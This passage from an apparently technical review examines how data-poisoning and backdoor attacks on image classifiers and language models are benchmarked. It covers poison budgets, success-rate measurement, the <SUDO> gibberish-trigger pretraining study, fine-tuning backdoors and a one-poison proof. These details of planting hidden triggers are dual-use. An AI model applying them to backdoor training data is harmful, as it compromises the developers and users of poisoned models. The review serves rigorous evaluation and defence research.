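| BadNets, faint trigger, Pang and colleagues | Pre-trained network | 3×3 patch, 80% transparent | 50 epochs of retraining | Trains the model | 72.4% |
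| BadNets, opaque trigger, Pang and colleagues | Pre-trained network | 3×3 patch, opaque | 50 epochs of retraining | Trains the model | 94.5% |

### Gradient matching at 45% and 79%

The first and third rows have the same attack, dataset, architecture and poison rate, but their scores are 34 percentage points apart. Chance cannot explain this gap, because the standard error on the 45% score is about 5 points and the higher score averages 900 combinations of target and wrong label, each tested on eight newly trained victim models.

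Xu and colleagues attacked only airplanes for their 79% figure, while the Maryland benchmark draws targets at random. Attacking only airplanes probably lowered their score. In a later experiment, they attacked 100 images from each class, half of them easy to classify and half hard, and the attacks succeeded least often on airplanes. The success rate for airplanes ranged from 57% to 74% depending on the wrong label, and both ends of that range were the lowest of the ten classes. If ordinary airplanes are also harder to attack than average, a random mix of targets would have scored above 79%, and the gap to explain is wider than 34 points.

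Some attacks may also have counted as successes only because the clean model already gave the target the attacker's chosen label. Xu and colleagues removed such cases from the later experiment but do not mention removing them from the 900. The effect should be small. If a clean network mislabels 10% of airplanes and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 1% of all attempts would succeed without any poisoning.

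That leaves the perturbation bound, the training and the attack's settings. Xu and colleagues don't give a value for ε, but they link to code released by Geiping and colleagues, who used ε = 16 for this network, so 16 is a reasonable guess. A limit of 16 rather than 8 should help the attacker, but it is hard to predict by how much. When Schwarzschild and colleagues imposed ε = 8 on the older attacks and kept their original conditions otherwise unchanged, the success rate of convex polytope fell only from 88% to 80%, while that of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%. They did not run this test on gradient matching.

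The training recipes differ in more than length. In the Maryland benchmark, the learning rate drops after epochs 100 and 150. Geiping and colleagues lower it at epochs 14, 24 and 35, and use a stronger penalty on large weights. It isn't obvious whether longer training should raise or lower the score. It takes the victim network through more weight settings that the attacker never tuned the poisons for, but it also gives the network more passes to learn from the poisons.

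Geiping and colleagues saw a drop from 90% to 45% under the Maryland conditions, which shows that protocol alone can produce a gap this large. The bound, the training and the targets all changed at once, so the drop does not show how much each contributed. Their 80% on ImageNet with ε = 8 weakly suggests that a tight bound does not always limit gradient matching to 45%, but ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in too many ways to settle the matter.

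An experiment could separate the two main suspected causes of the gap, the perturbation bound and the training recipe, by testing the same 100 targets under every combination of ε = 8 or 16 and 40 or 200 epochs. This would require 400 trained victims, which is few by the standards of this literature; Xu and colleagues report 72,000 attack instances for their main comparison. Until someone runs this experiment, the gap can only be attributed to the bound and the training recipe jointly, perhaps with some contribution from attack settings such as the number of random restarts.

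### Backdoors under different rules

The published results of the Maryland benchmark and TrojanZoo have no attack in common. For the Maryland benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the clean-label and hidden-trigger backdoors but not BadNets. For TrojanZoo, Pang and colleagues tested BadNets but neither of the other two. Readers therefore can't compare the same backdoor's results across the two suites. They can compare the clean-label backdoor's results under the different conditions in Schwarzschild and colleagues, and then ask why BadNets does so much better at the same poison rate.

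Like ordinary augmentation and normalization, a tighter bound or a different trigger pattern can nearly eliminate the clean-label backdoor's success. Tightening the bound from ε = 16 to ε = 8 cut the success rate from 86% to 10%. Replacing the trigger's pattern with the one from the hidden-trigger attack, at the same size, cut it from 86% to 2%. Enlarging the patch raised the rate from 86% to 97% at 5×5 pixels and 100% at 8×8.

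This exposes a gap in the benchmark's rules, which fix the size of a backdoor patch at 5×5 but not its pattern. For the clean-label backdoor, changing the pattern shifted the score by 84 points, while changing the size between 3×3 and 5×5 shifted it by 11. Two teams could follow the rules, run the same attack and still get very different scores because they chose different patterns.

The ranking of the two backdoors also depends on the protocol. With 5×5 patches and their original training conditions, the clean-label backdoor scored 97% and the hidden-trigger backdoor scored 33%. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark, their scores are too low and too close to rank them.

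BadNets reaches 72.4% or 94.5% in TrojanZoo with the same 1% of the data. Its attacker has three advantages: wrong labels, control of the training, and a trigger that can be much easier to see. Pang and colleagues blend the trigger into the image with a transparency α. As their results use the term, a pixel under the trigger becomes:

> αx + (1 − α)p,

where x is the original pixel and p is the trigger's color. (The formula printed in the paper has the two weights the other way round, which would make a trigger with α = 0 invisible, although the results treat α = 0 as opaque.) At α = 0.8, a pixel can still change by up to a fifth of the brightness scale, or 51 levels out of 255. The Maryland benchmark applies its bound to the whole poisoned image, patch included, so no pixel can change by more than 8 levels. What TrojanZoo counts as a faint trigger can be six times stronger than the strongest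 one that the Maryland rules allow in the training data.

Within TrojanZoo, BadNets moves from last place to first when the attacker and victim use different datasets. Pang and colleagues compared five attacks with an opaque 3×3 trigger. When the attacker prepared the network and the victim reused it on the same dataset, CIFAR-10, BadNets scored 94.5% and the other four scored 100%. When the attacker prepared the network on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and the victim reused it on CIFAR-10, BadNets led with 77%. TrojanNN, which tunes the trigger to excite particular neurons, was second with 26.9%, and the other three scored between 10% and 14.3%, close to random guessing among ten classes. Pang and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks fit the trigger and the network too closely to one dataset. People mostly reuse a network for a different task, so the second ranking is probably closer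 to ordinary practice.

Some smaller differences in rank are unreliable. In one TrojanZoo table, a reflection-based backdoor scores 52.1% with the faint trigger, below BadNets at 72.4%. In another, it scores 79.2%, above BadNets, though the other four attacks have identical scores in both tables. One of the two figures is wrong unless an unstated setting changed for that attack alone.

The choice of default trigger can also favor one type of method. On the ImageNet subset with a faint 7×7 trigger, an attack called IMC, which optimizes the trigger and the model together, scored 96.6%, while six other attacks scored between 11% and 12%. TrojanZoo and IMC share several authors. There is no sign that the setting was chosen to help IMC, and TrojanZoo reports that IMC's score fell to 14.3% in the transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. But a reader who saw only the faint-trigger results would overestimate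 how well IMC works in general.

### What a shared protocol is good for

Without benchmark suites, fair comparisons between most attacks would be impossible. Zhu and colleagues compared their convex polytope attack with feature collision, but they capped the change to each pixel for their own attack and only penalized the total change for feature collision. A higher score could then reflect a better attack or a looser limit. Pang and colleagues found the same problem with backdoors, where the papers that introduced TrojanNN and the latent backdoor used different triggers, datasets and networks.

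A fixed protocol also makes a score repeatable. Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the Maryland benchmark in 2020 and got 45% on ResNet-18, and Schwarzschild and colleagues published the same figure in 2021. The teams were not independent, since Tom Goldstein belonged to both, but their scores were at least directly comparable. To join the leaderboard, researchers must also post all 100 sets of poisoned images online. Anyone can then check a score by training victims on them, without repeating the computationally heavy step of making the poisons.

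The drawback is that researchers can tailor attacks to the benchmark, because its networks are public. Geiping and colleagues did this by crafting the poisons on all three of its architectures, which raised their average score from about 30% to about 41%. Using four ResNet-18 surrogates raised it only to 33%. Most of the gain to 41% came from VGG11, which the attacker now knew about. This is a legitimate attack, and a real attacker could also guess at popular architectures. But the 41% no longer measures how well the poisons transfer to an unfamiliar network, which was the purpose of testing on VGG11.

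A method tuned for one protocol can score lower under another. When Geiping and colleagues ran MetaPoison under their own conditions, it succeeded 42.5% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 90% for their own attack, gradient matching. They noted that MetaPoison's designers had tuned it for ε = 8 plus a change of color, so some of the difference may come from settings that did not suit the new test. For gradient matching, they chose settings with one group of random seeds and measured success with another, and they urged later researchers to draw new targets to prevent overfitting.

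There is little sign so far that researchers are tuning attacks for the Maryland leaderboard. The project page of Schwarzschild and colleagues lists only the six attacks from the original paper and omits even the 41% result. The more immediate risk is that researchers reuse the benchmark's defaults because they are familiar, whether or not they suit the question.

Schwarzschild and colleagues chose some of those defaults so that researchers with modest hardware could take part, rather than for realism. They kept the number of victim networks small and used only 25 trials for training from scratch on TinyImageNet. They also consider the transfer-learning budget, 25 poisons in a class of 250 images, large by realistic standards. A suite can show that gradient matching beats feature collision under these rules by a margin too wide to be chance. To estimate risk from gradient matching's 45% success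 rate, a developer would also need to know how likely an outsider is to get 500 optimized images into the training data, which neither the Maryland benchmark nor TrojanZoo measures.

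## Experiments on how to measure the attacker's budget

The Maryland benchmark's from-scratch budget on CIFAR-10 is 500 poisons, or 1% of the dataset. It is also 10% of one class, because the attacks in the benchmark take all their poisons from a single class and each class has 5,000 images. Other papers state the budget as a count, or as the money, effort or time an attack requires. A reader can convert between the count and the two percentages on any one dataset, but the conversion differs between datasets, and an attack that looks practical in one unit can look infeasible in another.

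### How the units diverge

In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, each class holds 0.1% of the images. An attacker who controls 10% of one class therefore controls 0.01% of the dataset, or 100 images out of a million. A 1% budget would be 10,000 images, ten times as many as the class contains. Schwarzschild and colleagues make this calculation for ImageNet and note that 0.01% is far below the poisoning rates in the literature. One website usually supplies only a few images of a class, so even 10% of a class may be hard to reach.

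| Setting | Poisons | Share of the dataset | Share of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 from scratch | 500 of 50,000 | 1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 transfer learning | 25 of 2,500 | 1% | 10% |
| TinyImageNet from scratch | 250 of 100,000 | 0.25% | 50% |
| 10% of a class, 1,000 classes | 100 of 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

Compared with the other from-scratch test, the TinyImageNet test lets the attacker poison half as many images and a quarter the share of the dataset, but five times the share of a class. The larger class share probably doesn't explain why Bullseye Polytope does so much better on TinyImageNet, because the attack still worked when Xu and colleagues poisoned only 50 TinyImageNet images, 10% of a class.

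Budgets can rank differently again when measured by the money or work an attack takes. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an estimate of about $60 for poisoning 0.01%, or about 40,000 images, of LAION-400M, a web dataset of roughly 400 million captioned images. Poisoning far fewer documents can take more work. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a language model's training data, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the data would have to post on about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 192,000 pages.

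### The Maryland dataset-size test

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the poison rate alone fully describes a budget. They held the rate at 1% while increasing the dataset from 500 CIFAR-10 images with 5 poisons to 50,000 images with 500 poisons. They tested each attack under its original training conditions.

| Poisons and training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
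|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 25 in 2,500 | 67% | 98% | 2% | 43% |
| 100 in 10,000 | 72% | 82% | 4% | 55% |
| 300 in 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 500 in 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Success varies by more than chance in every column, so the rate alone does not determine it. Two of the columns change steeply in opposite directions. Attacks therefore cannot be compared by rate when the datasets differ in size. Convex polytope looks far stronger than the clean-label backdoor at 500 images but far weaker at 50,000.

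In the convex polytope column, the attacker ended with 100 times as many poisons but succeeded about a quarter as often, so more poisons do not guarantee more success when the clean data also grow.

It is less clear why the clean-label backdoor improved. Its success rate stayed below 10% up to 200 poisons, then climbed to 30%, 68% and 92% as the count went from 300 to 500. The victim also had more data to learn from as the count rose. In this attack the victim trains from scratch, and even with 2,500 clean images, a ResNet-18 trained that way reached only 60% accuracy. The apparent threshold may owe as much to a better-trained victim as to the extra poisons.

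The error margins imply about 50 trials per point for three of the attacks and 100 for the hidden-trigger backdoor. Convex polytope scored 100% with 5 poisons in 500 images, but 88% in its baseline, which used the same setup. This gap is unexplained and chance would rarely produce it, though the fall to 26% is much larger.

The trends also depend on the training conditions. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test under their transfer-learning benchmark, the clean-label backdoor's success rate never exceeded 5%, and convex polytope's rose from 19% to 33% before falling to 4%.

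### Equal counts, different amounts of clean data

Comparing two experiments in the same appendix tests more directly whether the number of poisons determines success, although Schwarzschild and colleagues don't make this comparison. In one experiment, they kept the transfer-learning dataset at 2,500 images and increased the number of poisons. In the other, they kept the poisoning rate at 1%, so the dataset grew with the number of poisons. Both include runs with 50, 100 and 250 poisons, under otherwise identical conditions.

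| Poisons | Training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 23% | 24% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 59% | 38% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 93% | 49% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 14% | 2% |

Feature collision and convex polytope attacks become less effective when the same number of poisons is mixed into more clean data. With 250 poisons, making the dataset ten times larger cut the success rate of feature collision from 93% to 14% and that of convex polytope from 49% to 2%.

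The share of the class that is poisoned may explain much of this. In the dataset of 2,500 images, each class has 250, so 250 poisons replace all the clean dog images. In the dataset of 25,000, nine out of ten dog images are still clean, and they help keep in place the boundary between dogs and parrots that a targeted attack has to move.

### The near-constant count in language models

Experiments on language models produced nearly the opposite result. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities pretrained 72 models from scratch. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text.

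The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because an earlier study found that it uses computing power efficiently. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, the team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and ran every case three times.

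Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The poisons averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so its poison rate was 0.0035%. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so its rate was 0.00016%.

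| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict from what came before. They compared the output on 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training.

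The curves in Anthropic's summary of the study show some variation in the "near-constant" number of poisons required. With 250 poisoned documents, the 600-million-parameter model was the last to break down and broke down the least, although its poison rate was about 22 times that of the largest model. The backdoor appeared in it after roughly 150 to 250 poisons, compared with just over 100 in the 7-billion and 13-billion models. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart.

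Model size and data grew together in most of these runs, so larger models might have needed fewer poisons, offsetting the dilution. The runs on half and double the data check for this by keeping the model the same. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisons in all of these runs, but the runs cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smaller model sizes.

### When and how the poisons arrive

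Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia-6.9B, a public language model, from saved copies. This time the trigger was a phrase of three Latin-sounding words, and the backdoor switched the output from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisons the model had seen. The model also needed to see more poisons when they filled a larger part of each batch (the group of examples processed before each weight update).

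Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. In one test where poisoned batches contained only poisons, the attack needed about four such batches, or around 4,100 poisons at 1,024 examples per batch. This isn't directly comparable with the 250 poisons in the gibberish tests, because the behavior and the learning rate (the size of each weight change) also differed, but the required count clearly varies between attacks.

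The fine-tuning tests asked whether the pattern holds when a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisons required. They fitted this formula to the results:

> ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

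where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisons. Solving it for an ASR of 80% gives about 30 poisons among 1,000 examples and 34 among 100,000.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly when the team fine-tuned it to switch to German. It passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisons at dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, although the team did not repeat most of the largest runs. The formula fitted to this model predicts that 32 to 37 poisons would be enough, well below the number the runs needed, so these formulas are better evidence that the required number grows slowly than of its exact value.

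Training settings had a larger effect than dataset size. With 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisons at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. On Llama, poisons placed at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed because later clean data erased the backdoor. Poisons placed at the end worked if there were at least 100, but failed when the learning rate shrank toward zero during training.

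The Llama tests have a limitation that the percentages don't show. Souly and colleagues always included as many clean harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, as poisoned ones. The part of the dataset that grew was harmless conversation, so the attacker's budget, measured as a share of the harmful requests, was 50% in every run.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% after poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples in a dataset of 24,500. That is 90 poisoned examples, or 0.37% of the full dataset. An attack can therefore succeed by poisoning a small share of the relevant examples, and the number poisoned here is close to those in the 2025 tests.

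These results probably differ from the Maryland results because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger does. Training on clean photographs of dogs and parrots, by contrast, directly counteracts an attack that must make the model classify a parrot as a dog.

### Limits and evidence from 2026

The pretraining result covers simple behaviors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues chose writing gibberish and switching language because both are easy to measure during pretraining, but an attacker would usually want something more useful. The tests also used at most 40 tokens per parameter, so they don't cover a small model trained on far more data.

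Later training can remove the backdoor. In a simulation of safety training, Souly and colleagues taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut GPT-3.5-turbo's attack success rate to below 30%, and the full set brought Pythia's close to zero. Real safety training is broader and might miss the particular behavior an attacker planted. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, also deactivated the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning substantially weakened backdoors in software-engineering agents, but reinforcement learning afterwards could preserve what was left.

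*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests a more demanding goal, backdoors that affect how a model acts as an agent. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoor fired at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts after all the later training. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it fired on at most 1.4%. Some of the paper's runs use a 4-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 100 billion tokens. At that corpus size, 0.0005% is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 gibberish documents contain.

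This is evidence against assuming that 250 documents are enough for any behavior. It doesn't refute the claim that simple behaviors need a near-constant number of documents, because the poisoning rate and the document count fell together and several stages of training followed the poisoning. Each lower-rate result also comes from a single run.

The most direct counter-evidence comes from a fine-tuning study, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), in which poisoned data make a model answer someone called Michael in German. With 500 poisons, the effect faded as clean data grew past the point where a batch of 128 examples held fewer than one poison on average, which happens above 64,000 examples. With 1,500 poisons, the peak success rate stayed between 42% and 62% at every size tested, up to 400,000 clean examples, where a batch held 0.48 poisons on average. So an attack's success can be nearly independent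 of dataset size when the number of poisons is well above the minimum needed, but dilution can still defeat an attacker who is close to that minimum.

That minimum also depends on the model. Qwen3-8B learned the behavior from 500 poisons among 100,000 clean examples, but not from 400. With a training set of 30,000, Gemma-3-4b-it peaked at an average of 0% with 750 poisons, 4.7% with 1,500 and 42.7% with 3,000. Developers therefore cannot assume that a number of poisons found to be safe or dangerous for one model will be so for another.

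### How far others extend the claim

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) restates the 2025 result but notes that making a model output gibberish is different from making it steal data, and that the experiment doesn't prove 250 documents could install a complex behavior in a frontier model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* is less careful and presents dependence on the number of poisoned documents as a general property of poisoning.

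*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) goes furthest, stating on the basis of 41 earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care AI, including image classifiers and language models, regardless of dataset size. In its opening example, an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a million radiology images (0.025%), and the model begins to miss early lung cancers, mostly in certain demographic groups.

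That example differs from the language-model experiments in almost every important way. The network classifies images instead of predicting text, and the attack has no artificial trigger. The clean data also includes patients from the targeted groups, with correct diagnoses that would contradict the poisons. The Maryland results show that 250 poisons can lose most of their effect when an image dataset grows only tenfold. Those were clean-label attacks on single images, so they don't show what an insider who mislabels data could do, but they are enough to reject the claim as a general rule for image classifiers.

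Abtahi labels the scenarios as hypothetical and assigns medium confidence to the radiology scenario, partly by analogy with related fields. The warning that hospital staff could add bad data may well be right. But the claim that 250 poisoned images would be enough among a million needs to be tested on a medical image classifier, in an experiment that keeps the number of poisoned images fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

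### A backdoor from one poison

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor certain simple models. Earlier single-poison proofs assumed that the attacker knew the entire training set or its exact distribution, while this one assumes knowledge of only some general facts about the data and the training.

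The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies an input x by a list of weights f and predicts +1 if the score f·x is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Training chooses f to minimize:

> ½‖f‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x).

The first term keeps the weights small, the sum penalizes examples that the classifier gets wrong or barely right, and C sets the balance between them. The attacker must know the training method, C, the number of training examples n, the maximum length R of a clean input, and a bound B on the classifier's scores.

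The attacker picks a random direction and places one poison at distance r along it, with the label +1. When inputs have many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all the clean examples. Let τ be a limit on the cosine of the angle between the poison and any of them. The proof requires:

> r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

If training finished with the poison's score below 1, the poison would contribute Cr² to its own score and the clean examples could subtract at most CnτRr. The condition on r makes the difference larger than 1, which is a contradiction, so the trained classifier gives the poison a score of at least 1. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds B times the poison to any input. This adds at least B to the input's score, which was at least −B, so the result is never negative and the classifier predicts +1.

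The attacker still needs only one poison, but its required length grows roughly in proportion to the dataset size n. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, τ must be about 0.09 for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. The poison would have to be more than 4,000 times as long as the longest clean image, and a basic check on the range of the inputs would catch it.

Dataset size doesn't matter in one case. If the attacker knows a direction that is unused in the clean data, such as a pixel that is always black, any r above 1/√C is enough. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned linear model then behaves exactly like the clean one on ordinary inputs.

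They extend the result to linear regression, where the exact guarantee also requires the attacker to query the trained model, and to neural networks under narrower conditions. The networks must use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and have no bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer. Without bias terms, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so the attacker can strengthen the trigger until it outweighs everything else in the input. The layers must also be very wide, with weights that stay close to their random starting values, and the attacker must know how sharply the trained network's output can change near the poison. These results don't cover language models or the standard image classifiers in the Maryland benchmark.

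In experiments on seven datasets, a single poison made the model assign the attacker's label to every patched test input in the classification tasks. The poison was often much shorter than the proof requires. On CIFAR-10, simplified to vehicles versus animals, it was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger was about four times that length and probably could not be saved as an ordinary image file. Peinemann and colleagues state that they did not study whether a defender could detect the attack.

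### What a paper should report

A count of poisons means little without a limit on how large each one may be. One sufficiently extreme data point can have the same effect as many others, and Anthropic notes that an attacker who was sure of getting one web page into the training data could make the page longer. Papers should state the perturbation bound or the average length in tokens next to the count. For the largest model in the 2025 study, the full budget is 250 documents totaling 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion training tokens.

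They should also give the size of the dataset and of the part that competes with the poisons, such as the attacked class or the harmful requests. Readers can then calculate every percentage and check whether extra clean data competed with the poisons. It helps to say whether the poisons replace clean examples or are added to them. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds them, so a poison budget equal to 10% of the clean tokens makes up 9.1% of the final data.

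The same description should include the learning rate and the position of the poisons, because both changed the required count in the fine-tuning tests. It should also give the batch size so readers can work out how many poisons each batch held. A paper should also report the largest budget that failed. Knowing that 100 documents failed and 250 worked gives readers a far better idea of the threshold than a list of successes.

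To claim that the rate or the count determines success, researchers need to vary the amount of clean data while holding the count fixed, and then vary the count while holding the amount of clean data fixed. The Maryland dataset-size test held only the rate fixed, so both changed at once. It could therefore show that the rate is not a sufficient measure, but not what should replace it. If a paper draws conclusions about real attackers, it should also convert the count into attempts, using an estimate of how many poisons would get through collection and filtering. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set must plant far more than 250 if nearly all of them are lost at those stages.

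## Measuring success: targets, trials and error bars

Researchers compare poison budgets by the attack success rate (ASR) each one achieves, but they use the term for several quantities. An ASR can be the share of training runs in which the victim model gives one target the attacker's label. It can also be an average over many targets, or the share of triggered inputs that a backdoored model gives the attacker's label.

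Xu and colleagues fix one target image and a wrong label, train eight victim models on poisoned data, and count how many give the image that label. Schwarzschild and colleagues draw a new random target for each of 100 trials and train one victim per trial. Their 45% success rate for gradient matching on ResNet-18 could mean that the attack works about half the time on every target, or that it always works on 45 of the targets and never on the other 55.

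*BITE* (2022), which introduced a backdoor attack on text classifiers, measures attack success only on triggered inputs from classes other than the attacker's target class. If inputs from the target class were included, a perfect clean model would score 10% on a balanced ten-class dataset. The Maryland benchmark seems to score backdoors differently, since its error margins are consistent with 100 trials of one patched image each.

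Testing a backdoor on thousands of triggered inputs can make its attack success rate look more precise than it is. All of the inputs go through the same trained model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work if the victim trained again.

### What a clean model would have done

A test of a targeted attack needs a control, because models trained without poison sometimes give the target the attacker's label by mistake. For the control, experimenters train the same network on clean data and check which label it gives the target.

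In their largest experiment, Xu and colleagues dropped 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label because a clean model already gave the image that label. A single clean model could match at most 1,000 combinations, since there were 1,000 images and a model gives each image one label. They presumably dropped a combination if any of several clean models gave that label.

Averaging over all the wrong labels limits how much clean models' mistakes can inflate an attack's score. Clean models in the study labeled one car photograph correctly in fewer than 3% of checks, and the attack succeeded in 71 of 72 runs (98.61%), with eight trainings for each of nine wrong labels. Because a clean model gives the photograph only one label, clean models would have matched the attacker's label in about eight of the 72 runs at most, so poisoning must account for most of the successes. A test with only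 one wrong label has no such limit, because the clean model might give that label every time.

The problem is worse for some text backdoors. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained some classifiers on clean data and others on poisoned data, then tested both groups on the same triggered sentences. Some triggers were inserted words. Others were a writing style, such as poetry, or a sentence structure, which an attacker can add only by rewriting the whole sentence. The table shows results for BERT, a widely used language model.

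| Trigger | Dataset | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry style | Hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 points |
| Poetry style | Movie reviews | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 points |
| Sentence structure | Movie reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points |
| Sentence structure | Offensive posts | 3.76% | 99.19% | 95.43 points |
| Inserted words | Movie reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points |

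Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the high clean scores. Rewriting can produce sentences unlike anything in the training data, and a clean model often misclassifies them. It can also change the meaning, so that the attacker's label becomes the correct one. They propose reporting the difference between the poisoned and clean models' scores instead of the ASR.

The difference is a better measure, but it has a ceiling. When the clean model already scores 88.55%, even a perfect backdoor can add only 11.45 points. Another measure is the share of inputs that the clean model resisted but the poisoned model did not. If the poisoned model kept all the clean model's errors, the poetry trigger flipped 13% of these inputs on hate speech and 68% on movie reviews. The poisons therefore had a much larger effect on movie reviews than a difference of 14 points suggests. Papers should report both models'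 scores so that readers can calculate either measure.

### How many trials are enough

If each trial is independent and succeeds or fails, the standard error of a success rate p measured over N trials is:

> √(p(1 − p) / N).

For a success rate of p = 50% measured over N = 10 trials, the standard error is √(0.25 / 10), or about 16 percentage points. With 100 trials it is 5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many trials, which requires a lot of computation when each trial means training a network.

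| Experiments | Trials | Standard error at 50% | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-trigger backdoor, original CIFAR-10 tests | 10 | 16 points | 19% to 81% |
| Feature collision, original tests | 30 | 9 points | 32% to 68% |
| Convex polytope, original tests | 50 | 7 points | 36% to 64% |
| Maryland re-tests | 100 | 5 points | 40% to 60% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues report the trial counts for the original papers. The count of 30 doesn't apply to every feature-collision experiment, since the single-poison test on dogs and fish had 1,099 targets. Schwarzschild and colleagues also note that the feature-collision and convex-polytope papers used the same pre-trained networks in every trial, so the standard error doesn't include variation between networks.

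Comparing two attacks takes more trials than measuring one, because both scores contain chance error. When success rates are near 50% and each attack gets 100 separate trials, the rates have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With ten trials each, they have to differ by about 44 points. Testing both attacks on the same targets, as the Maryland benchmark does, helps because neither attack is then tested on an easier set.

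The standard error formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, and it gives an error of zero when no trial succeeds. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore set p to 50% whenever an experiment has fewer than five successes or failures, so 0 successes in 100 trials has an error of 5 percentage points. This is cautious, because an attack with a true success rate of 3% would fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time, which makes 0 in 100 fairly good evidence that the rate is below 3%.

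Repeated trainings on one target are no substitute for more targets. In the later experiment by Xu and colleagues, attacks on 100 airplanes with the hardest wrong label succeeded 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 42 points between images. With ten targets that varied this much and eight trainings for each, the standard error would be about 13 points. Treating the 80 trainings as independent would give 5.5 points. (Xu and colleagues picked these airplanes from both extremes of difficulty, so ordinary targets probably vary less.)

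### Fixed class pairs

Many papers test one pair of classes. The feature-collision paper mostly used poisons made from frog images to attack airplanes, and the convex-polytope paper used ship images to attack frogs. These pairs may have been unusually easy.

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured higher success rates on random pairs than on the attacks' original pairs. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair and 92% on random pairs. For convex polytope the rates were 83% and 88%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Their claim that success rates "change dramatically" under random sampling is too strong for these two results.

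Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that attack success depends on the classes chosen. For ships, gradient matching had an average attack success rate of 67% with the hardest wrong label and 93% with the easiest. For cats, even the hardest label gave 92%, while for airplanes the easiest gave only 74%. A paper that tested only cats would overstate how well the attack works in general.

### What an average hides

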